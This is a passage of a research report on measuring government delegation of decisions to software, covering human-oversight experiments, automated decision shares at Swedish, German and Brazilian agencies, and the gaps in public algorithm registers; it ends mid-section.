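Canadian prison staff override a comparable tool much more often. According to a statement to parliament published by openparliament.ca (2023), a prisoner's final security level matches the one recommended by the rating scale 75% of the time. For Black prisoners, staff chose a lower level than the scale in 16% of cases and a higher one in 9%. Officials in this kind of work therefore do override scores, but these figures don't show whether they override the right ones.

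### Experiments with people who review AI advice

An experiment can measure what the same kind of reviewer would have decided without the system, which agency data usually can't show. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran one with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Of the professionals, 460 decided unaided, 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. Each professional chose between the two applicants in each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a lending game, and the professionals' pay depended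 on how a chosen applicant had performed.

The professionals did not follow the AI closely. Even when it graded one applicant much higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They were also no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, although the researchers had warned them that relying on the generic one could lead to discrimination. Yet the advice changed their choices. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and against Italian applicants.

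The bias still affected decisions despite an override rate of around 45%, which would have looked like vigorous independent review. A reviewer can reject many individual recommendations and still lean towards the system on average. In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the study for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

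The study is better evidence about how advice influences people than about how often it misleads officials. None of the participants were deciding real cases, and a wrong choice cost them a few euros at most. The professionals were tested in the summer of 2023, so their results do not cover advice from the much more capable AI systems officials can use now.

Other experiments have had mixed results. *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022) tested a machine-learning version of RisCanvi on members of the public, students and professionals, some of whom used the real tool at work. They predicted more accurately whether released prisoners would return to prison within two years when they had the algorithm's help, so an agency that pushed its staff to override such a tool more often might get worse decisions. But in an experiment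 described in The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. These results suggest that good advice improves people's decisions but that they are bad at noticing when advice is poor.

### Whether oversight rules do more harm than good

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 such policies and argues that they rest on an untested assumption that people can provide the oversight required. Green thinks the evidence suggests they can't. He argues that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can point to the reviewer instead of fixing or abandoning the algorithm, and both agency and vendor can avoid responsibility when something goes wrong. Green would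 require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval before adopting the algorithm.

AlgorithmWatch reports that a prisoner would find it very difficult to appeal RisCanvi's result, because judges consider that the prison administration makes the decision. Having validators review the result therefore makes the algorithm harder to challenge, even if they never change its result.

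The best reply is that oversight sometimes works, and agencies can find out when. The article in The Parliament Magazine mentions child welfare experts who corrected mistaken algorithmic advice. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, proposes testing human oversight and not relying on it where it fails to prevent harm or makes things worse. Testing answers Green's first objection, since it replaces the unchecked assumption. It only partly answers the second, because an agency could show that its reviewers catch 80% of errors and still be using a system it should never have bought.

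The two positions are close, because Green also wants evidence that oversight works. They differ mainly on what should happen before a system goes into use and who should approve it. Both would produce the data missing from measurements of delegation, provided that agencies published the test results. A rule that only requires a human reviewer would show only that someone holds that post. It also gives agencies a reason to describe every review as meaningful, since under European law whether the restrictions on automated decisions apply can depend on that description.

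### What Dutch public bodies report about their own reviews

A Dutch study from December 2025 illustrates what researchers can learn from such descriptions. In *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025), mainly from the research firm Pro Facto, studied tools that select people or files for extra attention. They sent a questionnaire to 86 public service bodies and received 36 complete responses. After a follow-up question, 50 bodies had answered whether they used such tools. Of these, 22% did, 68% did not and 10% did not know. The researchers also held group interviews with staff who develop, introduce or use the tools at eleven bodies.

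Nearly all the bodies interviewed said that an official examines the substance of each file. Many also said that the risk score does not affect the official's judgment, because the tool only determines which files come first. The researchers did not test this in practice, and they describe the questionnaire results as indicative because the response rate was low. Some of the bodies were still working out which tools they had. The network of public service providers that commissioned the study accepted its findings in NPD's *Bestuurlijke reactie op Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (2026). The network saw no sign of fully automated decisions based on profiling, but acknowledged that the study was not representative.

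Some participants were more candid than the overall picture suggests. One said that human intervention can mean initialling a decision, so the official still does what the computer decided. Another body admitted that it falls just short of the AP's standard because its staff get no explanation of what the system did. A third had replaced a fixed list of steps with real room for judgement. Several bodies pointed out that when the rules leave no choice, an official following a decision tree adds little, and automation may even be fairer and less prone to error.

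The AP's standard comes from Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), the advice on risk selection that Dutch ministers adopted. As Drouen and colleagues explain, it requires the official to know how the selection works and how it influences the final decision. Yet some bodies hide the selection rules from staff so that they approach each file without prejudice. The legal scholar Çapkurt, whose criticism the study summarises, objects that the AP stresses what the official knows, while the EU court in the SCHUFA case stressed how far the output influences what the official does. Hiding the score passes the court's test because it limits the score's influence on the official, but it could fail the AP's because the official then knows too little about the selection.

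The bodies' central claim would not be hard to check. A body could take 400 files that a tool has selected, tell inspectors that the tool flagged the file for a random half, and tell them nothing for the rest. If inspectors found violations in 60 of the 200 labelled files and 40 of the 200 unlabelled ones, the difference would be 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 18, so the label would have affected their judgement. Some of the necessary procedures already exist, since a few bodies add random files to their lists and one hides both the score and the reason for selection from its advisers.

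Even a neutral inspector would not remove the effect of the tool's selection of files. Suppose 20% of the files in each of two neighbourhoods contain a violation, and the tool sends half the files from one neighbourhood for inspection but only a tenth from the other. Inspectors who find every violation in the files they receive will penalise 10% of the people in the first neighbourhood and 2% in the second, even though an official decides every one of those cases.

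## Counting automated decisions at the agencies that publish figures

Some agencies count the decisions that software made without an official. The share of an agency's decisions made this way is the best single measure of delegation, because automated systems differ enormously in how many cases they handle. In a survey by Riksrevisionen, Sweden's national audit office, 13 agencies reported automated decision-making in 112 processes. Software alone made 121 million of their decisions in 2019, an average of more than a million per process. By comparison, 1,000 registered tools that each advised officials on 1,000 cases a year would advise on one million decisions in total.

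The obvious weakness of this measure is that it counts every decision equally, so a learner's driving permit counts as much as a disability benefit, and an agency can reach a high share by automating only its easiest cases. The measure also omits advisory systems, however much they influence officials. It is therefore best to publish the share separately for each type of decision. Combining figures from different agencies requires weights, which a later section covers.

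### What to count

The share is a simple fraction:

automated share = D / N

N is the number of binding decisions of one type that an agency issued in a given period, and D is the number of those that took effect without an official acting on the individual case. Small differences in how an agency defines either number can greatly change the result.

The Swedish agencies made 148 million decisions about people and firms in 2019. Of these, 137 million went through processes with some automation, and software made 121 million from start to finish. Fully automated decisions were therefore 82% of the total and 88% of those in processes with some automation. Counting every decision in those processes as automated would raise the share of the total to 93%.

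The gap is wider in Brazil, where the social security institute (INSS) decides claims for pensions and other benefits. According to the *Relatório de Avaliação* (2023), an audit by the federal comptroller general (CGU), software made 1,325,387 decisions at INSS in 2022. That was 24.5% of decisions on the five benefits in the auditors' figures, but only about 13% of the 10.3 million decisions INSS made on all benefits.

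Counting renewals can greatly change the automated share. Suppose an agency decides 100,000 new claims, 20,000 of them automatically, and its software also renews 300,000 existing permits. The automated share is 20% without the renewals and 80% with them. A renewal is a binding decision if the permit would otherwise lapse, so it should be counted, but on a separate line. An annual tax assessment is a new decision each year because it sets a new amount.

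Payments usually shouldn't be counted as decisions. A monthly payment carries out an earlier decision and changes nobody's legal position. If officials approve 50,000 grants and software pays each one in 12 instalments, counting the payments would produce an automated share of 92% at an agency where officials decided every case. When software recalculates the amount or stops the payment, that is a new decision and should be counted.

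Another choice is whether to divide by claims received or by decisions made. The two rates differ whenever a backlog grows or shrinks. If an agency receives a million claims and closes 800,000 of them, including 400,000 automatically, it has automated 40% of its claims and 50% of its decisions. INSS's official indicator divides the number of claims that its two benefit systems completed automatically by the number of benefits requested, according to its internal audit *Automação da Análise dos Requerimentos de Benefícios* (2026). But the same audit describes the 2025 target as 55% of the claims that INSS *completed*.

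This matters at INSS because its backlog is large and changes with the law. INSS's *Relatório de Avaliação do Plano Anual de Ação 2025* (2026), the institute's review of its own targets, reports that at one point in 2025, about 660,000 of the 897,000 pending claims for one means-tested benefit were on hold while INSS adapted its systems to new rules on biometric registration and household income. Claims on hold are undecided but still count as requests, so they lower the official indicator.

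Repeat applications inflate both numbers. The internal auditors examined 261 claims that software had refused in the first half of 2025 and found that 78 of the applicants applied again. One person applied ten times in six months. If the software refused all ten claims, that person would account for ten automated decisions, so it helps to publish the number of people alongside the number of decisions.

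Finally, an agency may use "automated" more loosely than D's definition allows. Under the INSS ordinance on automation, a claim counts as automated if at least one stage doesn't require staff. The official indicator covers only the last stage, and the internal auditors point out that it doesn't show whether staff took part earlier.

### The published figures

The table covers four sets of figures. The authority grades and the labels in the technology column are new to this report, and the shares for Sweden and INSS are calculated from the published counts.

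| Agency | Decision type | Share automated | Authority grade | Technology | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 Swedish agencies | All decisions about people and firms | 82% (2019) | Varies by process | No AI; probably rule-based | One year only |
| Tax offices, Baden-Württemberg | Income tax assessments | 18% (2025) | 4 or 5 | No AI; probably rule-based | One year only |
| INSS, Brazil | Claims for five benefits | 11.9% (2021), 24.5% (2022) | 5 | Mainly rule-based | Up 12.7 points |
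| Student Loans Company, England | Advanced Learner Loans | More than 50% (average over 12 years) | 5 | Rule-based | Not given |

The Swedish figure, more than 100 million automated decisions a year, is the broadest. The auditors found that central government had made automated decisions since the 1970s and that none of the 13 agencies used AI to make them, so a state could delegate decisions on this scale without AI. *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020), the Swedish National Audit Office's English summary of the audit, lists the three types of decision that the auditors examined closely: parental benefit, the annual taxation of private individuals and learner's permits. The auditors concluded that automation had made the agencies more effective and efficient, but that control and follow-up were inadequate. The survey is now seven years old and covers a single year,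 so it can't show whether the share of automated decisions is rising.

Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Steuerverwaltung* (2026) reports that software handled 18% of all tax cases in the southern German state from start to finish in 2025. In those cases, a risk management system had found no reason for an official to look at the return. The finance ministry gave the figure to clear up a misunderstanding. Members of the state parliament had written that the finance minister said in November 2025 that AI systems were already processing 18% of income tax returns. They asked how many returns, and what percentage, AI had processed in each year from 2022 to 2024. The ministry replied that AI had processed none, though tax offices did use it for research, translation and summaries of public information.

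The members had asked about AI, so the ministry could answer without giving the automated share for 2022, 2023 or 2024. It may well have those figures, since it has a name for the measure, the *Autofallquote*. The authority grade is also uncertain, because the ministry didn't say whether the software only accepts returns as filed (grade 4) or can also disallow a deduction without an official (grade 5).

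The Swedish total in the table covers every kind of decision at 13 agencies, including very simple ones, while the Baden-Württemberg figure covers a single type of decision that often involves receipts and personal circumstances. The table therefore does not show that Sweden has automated four times as much as Baden-Württemberg. A fair comparison would need the automated share of income tax assessments in both places in the same year.

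### How INSS decides a claim

The Brazilian figures are the most useful because they separate approvals from refusals and cover two consecutive years. INSS began automating decisions in September 2017 with old-age pensions for urban workers. Maternity pay followed in February 2018 and pensions based on years of contributions in May 2018.

When a claim arrives, the software compares it with government databases and attaches labels to it, such as "not found in the welfare register". INSS staff define combinations of labels, answers and attachments, called scenarios, and assign an action to each. Depending on the scenario, the software requests more documents, sends the claim to a benefit system for a decision, or refuses it immediately. It checks whether the applicant has uploaded a document in a particular field, but it doesn't read the document. In the most common scenarios, it requests more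 from the applicant, and a member of staff then looks at the claim.

For the two main pensions, the software runs a simulation that treats every period of work in the national database, and every period the applicant has added, as valid. If the applicant would still not qualify, it refuses the claim. This is a cautious way to automate refusals, but CGU objected that an immediate refusal prevents staff from examining any corrections the applicant asks for, which INSS's own rules require.

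INSS also has a tool that uses machine learning to group similar pending claims and suggest new scenarios. A learned model may therefore help choose which claims INSS automates, even where a fixed scenario decides the individual claim, so the table describes the technology as "mainly" rule-based. CGU left the tool out of its audit because it was at an early stage.

### What moved the Brazilian share

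Between 2021 and 2022, the automated share of decisions on the five benefits rose 12.7 percentage points, from 11.9% to 24.5%. The rows below break down this rise using CGU's counts. Each row gives a group of automated decisions as a percentage of *all* decisions on the five benefits.

| | 2021 | 2022 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated approvals | 6.9% | 8.4% | +1.5 |
| Automated refusals | 4.9% | 16.1% | +11.1 |
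| – disability benefit, recorded or declared work | 0.3% | 2.2% | +1.9 |
| – maternity pay, applicant had not stopped work | 0 to 0.2% | 1.0% | +0.8 to +1.0 |
| All automated decisions | 11.9% | 24.5% | +12.7 |

Refusals account for 88% of the increase in automated decisions. From 2021 to 2022, the share of approvals made by software rose from 14% to 19%, while the share of refusals rose from 10% to 30%. An agency that published only the total could truthfully describe this as faster service through automation, and readers could not tell that most of the additional decisions were refusals. INSS's official indicator has this flaw because it does not separate approvals from refusals or one benefit from another.

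Two rules explain part of the rise. Applicants for maternity pay had to answer yes or no when the form asked whether they had stopped paid work from the start of their leave. In August 2022, INSS introduced a scenario that automatically refused the claim if the answer was no. Refusals for this reason, both automated and manual, rose from 7,064 in 2021 to 60,379 in 2022, of which software made 51,883. CGU thought many applicants could have misread the question as asking whether they had left their jobs for good. Staff had refused fewer than 1,000 claims a month on this ground, while the software refused more than 10,000 in some months, so it probably refused claims that officials would not have refused.

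The other rule concerned a benefit for people with disabilities. Starting in July 2021, software refused applicants who appeared to have a job, either because the national database showed one without an end date or because they had declared paid work in the welfare register. Old jobs often stay open in the database by mistake. The software made about 13,000 of these refusals in the second half of 2021 and 120,220 in 2022. On 30 December 2022, the government issued an ordinance barring refusals based on declared work alone. The following month, INSS refused 112 people on this ground, 28 of them automatically.

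Together, the two rules account for 2.7 to 2.9 of the 12.7 points, or a little over a fifth of the increase. The figure is a range because CGU doesn't divide the 2021 maternity refusals into automated and manual. The calculation assumes that without these rules staff would have decided the same claims, leaving the total number of decisions unchanged. The remaining 10 points or so could come from other new scenarios, better data or a different mix of claims, and the published counts can't separate these. But the two rules show that an automated share can rise or fall by a couple of points without any advance in technology. Under the same assumption, the 2022 share would have been about 22.3% if the December ordinance had applied all year.

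Some of the automated refusals may not meet the definition of a delegated decision. In 2022, software refused 177,633 disability claims because the applicant did not meet the disability criterion or had no long-term impairment. These claims normally involve a medical examination and a social assessment, so the software probably applied a judgement that an official had already made. Removing these refusals lowers the 2022 share from 24.5% to about 21%. CGU gives no similar breakdown for 2021, so the rise can't be corrected the same way.

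Counting approvals and refusals separately has limits too, because a decision recorded as an approval can also be a partial refusal. The internal auditors looked at 60 pensions that software had approved in 2025, and 29 were lower than the amount the applicant had seen in the simulation. In one case the simulation showed 5,776 reais a month and INSS awarded 2,539. The simulation had counted periods of work with unresolved problems, which the software then left out without first asking the applicant for proof.

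### Extending the series after 2022

Later figures don't continue the same series. Brazil's federal audit court found that INSS handled 2.2 million claims automatically in 2023, 70% more than the year before, according to Anota Manaus. That agrees fairly well with CGU's count of 1.3 million for 2022. Part of the growth may come from wider scope, since an ordinance of December 2022 had allowed automatic refusals for two more benefits. The internal audit then counted 543,419 automated decisions in the first half of 2025, of which 280,231 were refusals. It covered only six benefits and left out disability benefits, which had produced more than half of the automated refusals in 2022. Doubling its count gives about half the 2023 total, but the difference in coverage means this doesn't show that automation fell.

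INSS aimed for 55% by December 2025. JML Grupo's *TCU identifica falhas em sistema de concessão automática de benefícios do INSS* (2026), a summary of an audit court ruling from June 2026, describes a target of 50% for automatic *approvals* and reports no significant progress toward it. This may be a different indicator or a loose description of the same one. Both percentages are targets, so a forecaster shouldn't use either as the current share until someone publishes the underlying counts.

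Rebuilding the series requires the total number of decisions for each benefit as well as the number of automated ones. A monthly bulletin on the Brazilian government's website, gov.br (2026), supplies some of the data, reporting 1.01 million claims and 572,000 approvals in December 2025. Many of the approvals were for claims from earlier months, and many of the new claims were still waiting, so subtracting approvals from claims does not give the number of refusals.

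The records may also have gaps. According to Correio da Manhã (2025), the audit court gave INSS 180 days to prevent staff or software from approving or refusing benefits without an entry in its task management system. Any count taken from that system would have missed decisions made without an entry.

### Whether the automated refusals were right

Brazil's audit court has also published some evidence on the quality of the decisions. It found faults in 13.2% of the manual refusals it examined from 2023, and in 10.94% of the automated refusals from January to May 2024. The software did slightly better on those figures, but another 28.64% of the automated refusals contained inconsistencies that could have led to a wrong refusal. If all of those were wrong too, the error rate would be about 40%. Staff also tend to get the harder claims, so even an accurate count of errors would not show whether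 software or staff would do better on the same claims.

The 2026 internal audit found that in 110 of the 261 automated refusals it examined (42%), the software had relied on an answer that conflicted with the applicant's own documents or with the national database. This is predictable when software checks that a document exists without reading it. Some of these applicants may not have been entitled to the benefit, but an official who opened the file could have seen the conflict.

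Appeals are harder to interpret. Appeals against automated refusals rose from 10,915 for claims refused in 2021 to 50,464 for those refused in 2022, which concerned CGU, but automated refusals rose almost as fast. People appealed against only 5.8% of the automated refusals made in 2022, compared with 7.2% of manual refusals. A low appeal rate could mean that the refusals were correct, or that applicants found it easier to apply again, which 30% of those in the internal auditors' sample did.

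### Missing figures and how to ask for them

Apart from the Swedish total, the figures in the table cover taxes, social benefits and student loans. The table has no separate share for fines, immigration or policing. Verboeket and van den Brink report that three Dutch surveys found 74 AI applications in government in 2019, 165 in 2021 and 266 in 2024. These counts can't be turned into a share of decisions. The best places to look for more data are agencies that make many similar decisions, such as Norway's welfare agency, the Dutch fine-collection agency, the Canadian visa service and Australia's social security agency.

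In federal countries, it also matters which government receives the request. In reply to a parliamentary question about tax office staffing, the German federal government wrote that it publishes only national totals, and that it needs a state's consent to publish that state's figures (Bundestag (2025)). If the same practice applies to automated assessments, a researcher who wants state figures would have to write to each of the 16 states.

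A freedom-of-information request should define the thing it asks for and avoid the word "AI", given what happened in Baden-Württemberg. Spanish law offers a good starting point. Ferrari Zumbini (2026), in *Regulatory Framework, Procedural Requirements, and Infrastructural Aspects of Automated Administrative Decisions*, explains that it defines an automated administrative action as one that a public body performs entirely by electronic means, with no civil servant directly involved. The request below adapts that definition:

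> For each type of decision listed in the annex and each calendar year from 2019 to 2025, please provide:
>
> 1. The number of decisions the agency issued to individuals and organisations. Please count first applications and renewals separately, and leave out payments that only carry out an earlier decision.
> 2. The number of those decisions in which no member of staff took a direct part between receiving the case and issuing the decision.
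> 3. Both numbers, divided into decisions that granted the whole request, granted part of it, refused it, or imposed a charge or penalty.
> 4. The number of decisions under point 2 that the agency changed after an objection, appeal or internal review.
> 5. The date and a short description of each change to a law, form or processing rule that altered which cases the software decides.
> 6. Whether the software applies rules written by people, uses a model trained on data, or does both.
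>
> Please include software of any age, whether or not the agency regards it as artificial intelligence. If the agency does not hold the number in point 2, please provide the number of cases that a system account closed, and any document explaining how the agency records who closed a case.

Point 5 makes it possible to separate changes in the rules from changes in technology. If a new deduction requires staff to look at receipts, the automated share can fall even though the software is as good as before. In *Wie holen wir die mehr als 800 Millionen Euro echte Steuerschulden rein?* (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, 2025), a member of Berlin's parliament similarly asked which changes to tax law since 2016 had created additional manual checks.

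The request includes its last paragraph because agencies usually have to release only the records they already hold, and many have never calculated an automated share. Counts by system account can miss automated decisions. Dutch fines for lapsed vehicle inspections carried the code of an official who had not looked at them, so a requester should also ask for the number of decisions under each staff code. If one code has 50,000 decisions in a year, a person probably did not read each file.

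If the agency refuses altogether, a researcher can still use its staffing figures to calculate the most decisions officials could have checked properly. Suppose it issues two million decisions a year and employs 40 people to handle them, each working 1,600 hours. Their combined 64,000 hours allow just under two minutes per decision. If a proper check takes ten minutes, they could have checked at most 384,000 decisions, or 19%. At least 81% therefore went out with no official involved or after only nominal review. The estimate can't distinguish between the two, but it gives the researcher a specific figure to ask the agency about in a follow-up request.

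## What public algorithm registers record and leave out

Most agencies do not publish the share of decisions that their software makes alone, so researchers often turn to algorithm registers. A detailed entry can be enough to grade a system on the authority scale. The Student Loans Company's entry, for example, shows that its software refuses applicants with no official involved. Many other entries leave out who decides, and many systems have no entry.

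### How a system gets into a register

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than one in five of 135 countries require disclosure of the government's own algorithms. Where registers exist, public bodies usually describe their own systems, and the pressure on them to do so varies.

The Dutch register relies on voluntary cooperation. In 2025, the interior ministry told parliament that it did not yet want a legal duty to register (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). Ministries had promised to enter the high-risk AI systems they use by the end of that year. The register also has a category for "impactful" algorithms. *Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* (Open State, 2024), by a Dutch transparency group, describes these as algorithms that bring the government into direct contact with residents,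 such as software that helps to grant benefits or issue parking fines. The category therefore includes both systems that advise on decisions and systems that make them.

Since February 2024, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard has required British central government departments and some of the public bodies they sponsor to publish entries on their algorithmic tools. According to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026), the standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions with public impact or interact directly with the public. Tools for internal analysis or administration are generally exempt, and bodies can withhold sensitive details on the same grounds as under freedom-of-information law. A senior official in each body is responsible for the accuracy of its entries. Nobody outside the body checks them, and there is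 no penalty for failing to publish one.

In the United States, OMB's memorandum M-25-21 requires federal agencies to list their AI use cases every year, with exemptions for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, which accounts for most of the delegated decisions documented so far. About 10% of the tools in the British register are rule-based, including the Student Loans Company's rules engine. An American agency would not have to list the same engine.

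Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found entries from only 42 of the more than 200 federal departments and agencies. Some of the others may not use AI, but the register does not distinguish them from those that use it but have not listed it.

China enforces registration much more strictly, but its register covers the services of private companies, so counting the entries would not show how the Chinese state makes decisions. A company that skips registration can lose the right to launch its service. By November 2025 the register contained 5,822 algorithms, mostly for generative AI.

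### Which fields the registers have in common

*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compares 8,368 records from 17 national registers and international databases, covering 72 countries. The US inventory supplied 3,611 of the records and the Dutch register 1,507, together about 61% of the total. The paper matches each register's columns to a list of 23 common fields, then checks which fields each register had and how often public bodies filled them in.

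Every register had fields for the system's name and the responsible organisation. Fifteen had one for the type of technology, and 14 had fields for a description and for the system's status, such as pilot or in operation. Fields that would help a coder establish who decides, or what a person can do about the decision, were much rarer:

| Field | Registers that have it |
|---|---|
| Way to appeal | United States |
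| Legal basis | France, Netherlands |
| Risks | Netherlands, United States |
| External evaluation | France, United States |

The result for appeals may be too low, because the Student Loans Company's entry in the British register describes its appeals process. Either the British template has a place for this that Das and Guha classified differently, or the company volunteered the information. Coders should therefore read the entries even where the comparison shows no relevant field.

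Human involvement is the most useful of the 23 fields for measuring delegation. Das and Guha used it for columns with different meanings, including "human review required", "human intervention" and "human involved in the final decision". An official who takes part in every final decision points to grade 2, but one who can intervene may never see the case, as with the English student loans. Counting the registers that have a human involvement field would hide this difference, so coders need the original wording of both the column and the answer.

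Agencies leave many fields blank in some registers. The US inventory had the most fields, 21 of the 23, but on average each was filled in for only 54.9% of records. In the Argentine, Colombian, Mexican and Singaporean registers, agencies had filled in every available field, though Argentina had only five fields and Singapore eight. The average US record therefore has about 11 or 12 completed fields (21 × 0.549), more than a complete record from Singapore. Across all the registers, 61.5% of the fields were complete for every record and 12.8% were less than half complete.

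Researchers coding a register should distinguish between a field the register lacks and one an agency left blank. If a register has no field for appeals, the omission is not evidence about any agency's practice. If an agency left the field blank, it may have had nothing to report or may have skipped the question, and a researcher can ask which.

Totals also include many systems that are not in use. Among records with a known status, 49.5% described operational systems, 26.9% systems in development and 16.6% pilots. In the Dutch register 91% were operational, but 44.6% of the American entries, or about 1,600, described systems still in development. NASA was the largest contributor to the US inventory, with 14.6% of the records. It makes few decisions about benefits or fines, so even a complete list of its AI systems would add little to a measure of delegation.

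The registers also don't seem to be growing more alike. For each pair of registers, Das and Guha divided the number of fields both had by the number that at least one had, and the average was 0.53. Pairs launched within two years of each other averaged 0.54 and other pairs 0.50, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Researchers comparing decision authority across countries will have to recode the entries themselves for some time.

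### What the Canadian entries reveal about who decides

Das and colleagues read all 409 entries in Canada's register. About 86% of the systems are for government employees, which the researchers describe as internal use for efficiency. Some of these systems may still affect the public, since their users could include border officers and caseworkers who decide on benefits. A system that refuses applications by itself might have no obvious user, or the register might list the employees who maintain it as its users.

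The fields listed in the study include a description, the main users, the status, the data sources, the results and the supplier, but none records who makes the decision. A coder learns this only if the department mentioned it in the description, as some did. For example, the border agency wrote that its Security Screening Automation flags "pre-determined areas of concern" and that officers make the final decisions, which supports grade 2.

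Another border system, Fuzzy Search, ranks matches and flags travellers and goods as high-risk. It uses 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register, but its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review the flags. A flag could be a hint that an officer may ignore, or it could trigger a compulsory search. The grade is "unknown" because the entry doesn't record an official's decision between the flag and its legal effect.

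The entry for Electronic SIN Automation leaves out a different detail, whether the system itself issues the social insurance number (SIN) that people need to work in Canada. The system uses computer vision to verify identity documents "when certain criteria are met", but it could then either issue the number or pass the checked file to an official. It belongs at grade 4 or 5 in the first case and at grade 1 or 2 in the second.

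The immigration department uses a tool called Chinook in processing visas and permits, but the researchers did not find it under that name. It may appear under another name, so it can help to search for a known system by department and task as well.

The Algorithmic Impact Assessments that Canada's Directive requires should fill some of these gaps. But Das and colleagues cite a project at Western University that found published government assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools, so a coder will usually have to work without one. The figure doesn't measure how many departments broke the rule, because the Directive may not cover all 303 tools.

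### Blank answers and old entries

The Dutch interior ministry asked the government's internal audit service, Auditdienst Rijk, to check the quality and completeness of register entries. According to Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026), the auditors examined 37 entries from ten central government bodies. The administrative fields were almost always correct, but most of the substantive fields did not follow the publication standard. The field for impact assessments was empty in two-thirds of the entries, and outsiders could not understand a third of the entries. Where entries were supposed to weigh an algorithm's advantages against its disadvantages, they usually listed only advantages.

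Most importantly for coverage, five of the ten bodies had no procedure for registering software they buy, and two of them called such software a blind spot. It was also unclear whether the developer or the user should make the entry. If each expects the other to do it, a widely used product could go unregistered by every agency that runs it. However, the auditors started from existing entries, so their results cannot show what share of systems is missing.

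Germany does not yet have a national register. Its nearest equivalent, the Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten, is a voluntary platform for AI in the federal administration. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) assessed the platform against a checklist based on a proposal for a national register. In May 2026 the platform listed 115 active systems and 205 others at various stages of planning or withdrawal. It had fields for data protection impact assessments, but these were blank for every system the paper analysed. Because the platform is for AI, it also has no obvious place for rule-based software like the systems behind Baden-Württemberg's automatic tax assessments.

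Peljto and colleagues also describe a standard, developed with help from nine cities in the Eurocities network, that comes closer to recording what is needed to measure delegation. It requires cities to explain how people can intervene and object, and to say whether the use is descriptive, diagnostic, predictive or prescriptive. This is still not enough to grade the delegation, because a prescriptive system might recommend a refusal to an official or issue it directly. The answers are free text, and cities choose whether to take part.

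A full entry can also be out of date. In 2022, two English police forces registered DARAT, a tool to help officers grade the risk of further domestic abuse. They listed 46 risk factors in the entry and promised an impact assessment before deployment. Pi and colleagues found that by 2025 the forces had neither added the assessment nor updated their plans. Other sources showed that the project was on hold, so a coder relying on the entry alone would have wrongly recorded it as still moving towards deployment. British rules require updates after substantive changes, but they set no deadline and let each body decide what counts as substantive.

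### Two Dutch estimates of coverage

A register's coverage is the share of systems in use that it lists. Neither of two Dutch figures from 2024, 5% and 2%, measures coverage exactly, though both are often used for that purpose.

The first coverage figure comes from the Netherlands Court of Audit's survey of 70 government organisations, which counted 433 AI systems. Only 5%, about 22, were in the register. But 167 of the systems were still experiments, and the organisations did not have to register everything. Even if all 22 registered systems were among the 120 in use, the register would have covered only about 18% of those. The survey was about AI, so it gives no coverage figure for ordinary rule-based software.

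Open State's 2% depends much more on an assumption. On 2 December 2024 the register had 610 entries, including 286 in the "impactful" category. The developers of a Dutch human rights assessment for algorithms had estimated that a public body has ten impactful algorithms on average. Open State multiplied this by 1,600 public bodies to get 16,000, and 286 is 1.8% of that.

The figure of 16,000 is an estimate that depends on the average number of algorithms assumed per body. If the average were five, coverage would be 3.6%, and if it were two, about 9%. The estimate also counts the same product again at every body that uses it. That is reasonable for a register in which each body reports its own use, but the number of different algorithms would be smaller. Open State's report has firmer evidence that many entries were missing. Only 114 of the 342 municipalities had published anything, and five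 of the 15 ministries had published nothing.

The systems missing from registers are unlikely to be a random sample of those in use. Peljto and colleagues cite earlier research by Cath and Jansen, who found that the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers listed mostly uncontroversial uses and no welfare fraud detection or predictive policing. A less clear-cut omission is an algorithm that the Dutch benefits agency has used since 2022 to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that it can offer them help. The agency had still not registered it in December 2026, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026). The Court of Audit had worried that fraud investigators could see what parents told their advisers. The omission matters to those parents, but it would not change a count of delegated decisions, because the algorithm only selects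 people for an offer.

A more useful test for measuring delegation would start from systems already known to decide alone. Researchers could collect 40 of them from agency statistics, court judgments and audits, then look each one up in the register. If 14 had entries, coverage would be 35%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 22% to 50%. This figure would probably be too high, because well-known systems may be more likely to have entries. Researchers could also weight each system by the number of decisions it makes each year to find what share of decisions the register covers. That share could be large even if most systems are missing.

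### Estimating the missing systems from two lists

Capture-recapture is a method that uses two incomplete lists to estimate how many things are on neither. Biologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If half the second batch has marks, they probably marked about half the fish in the lake.

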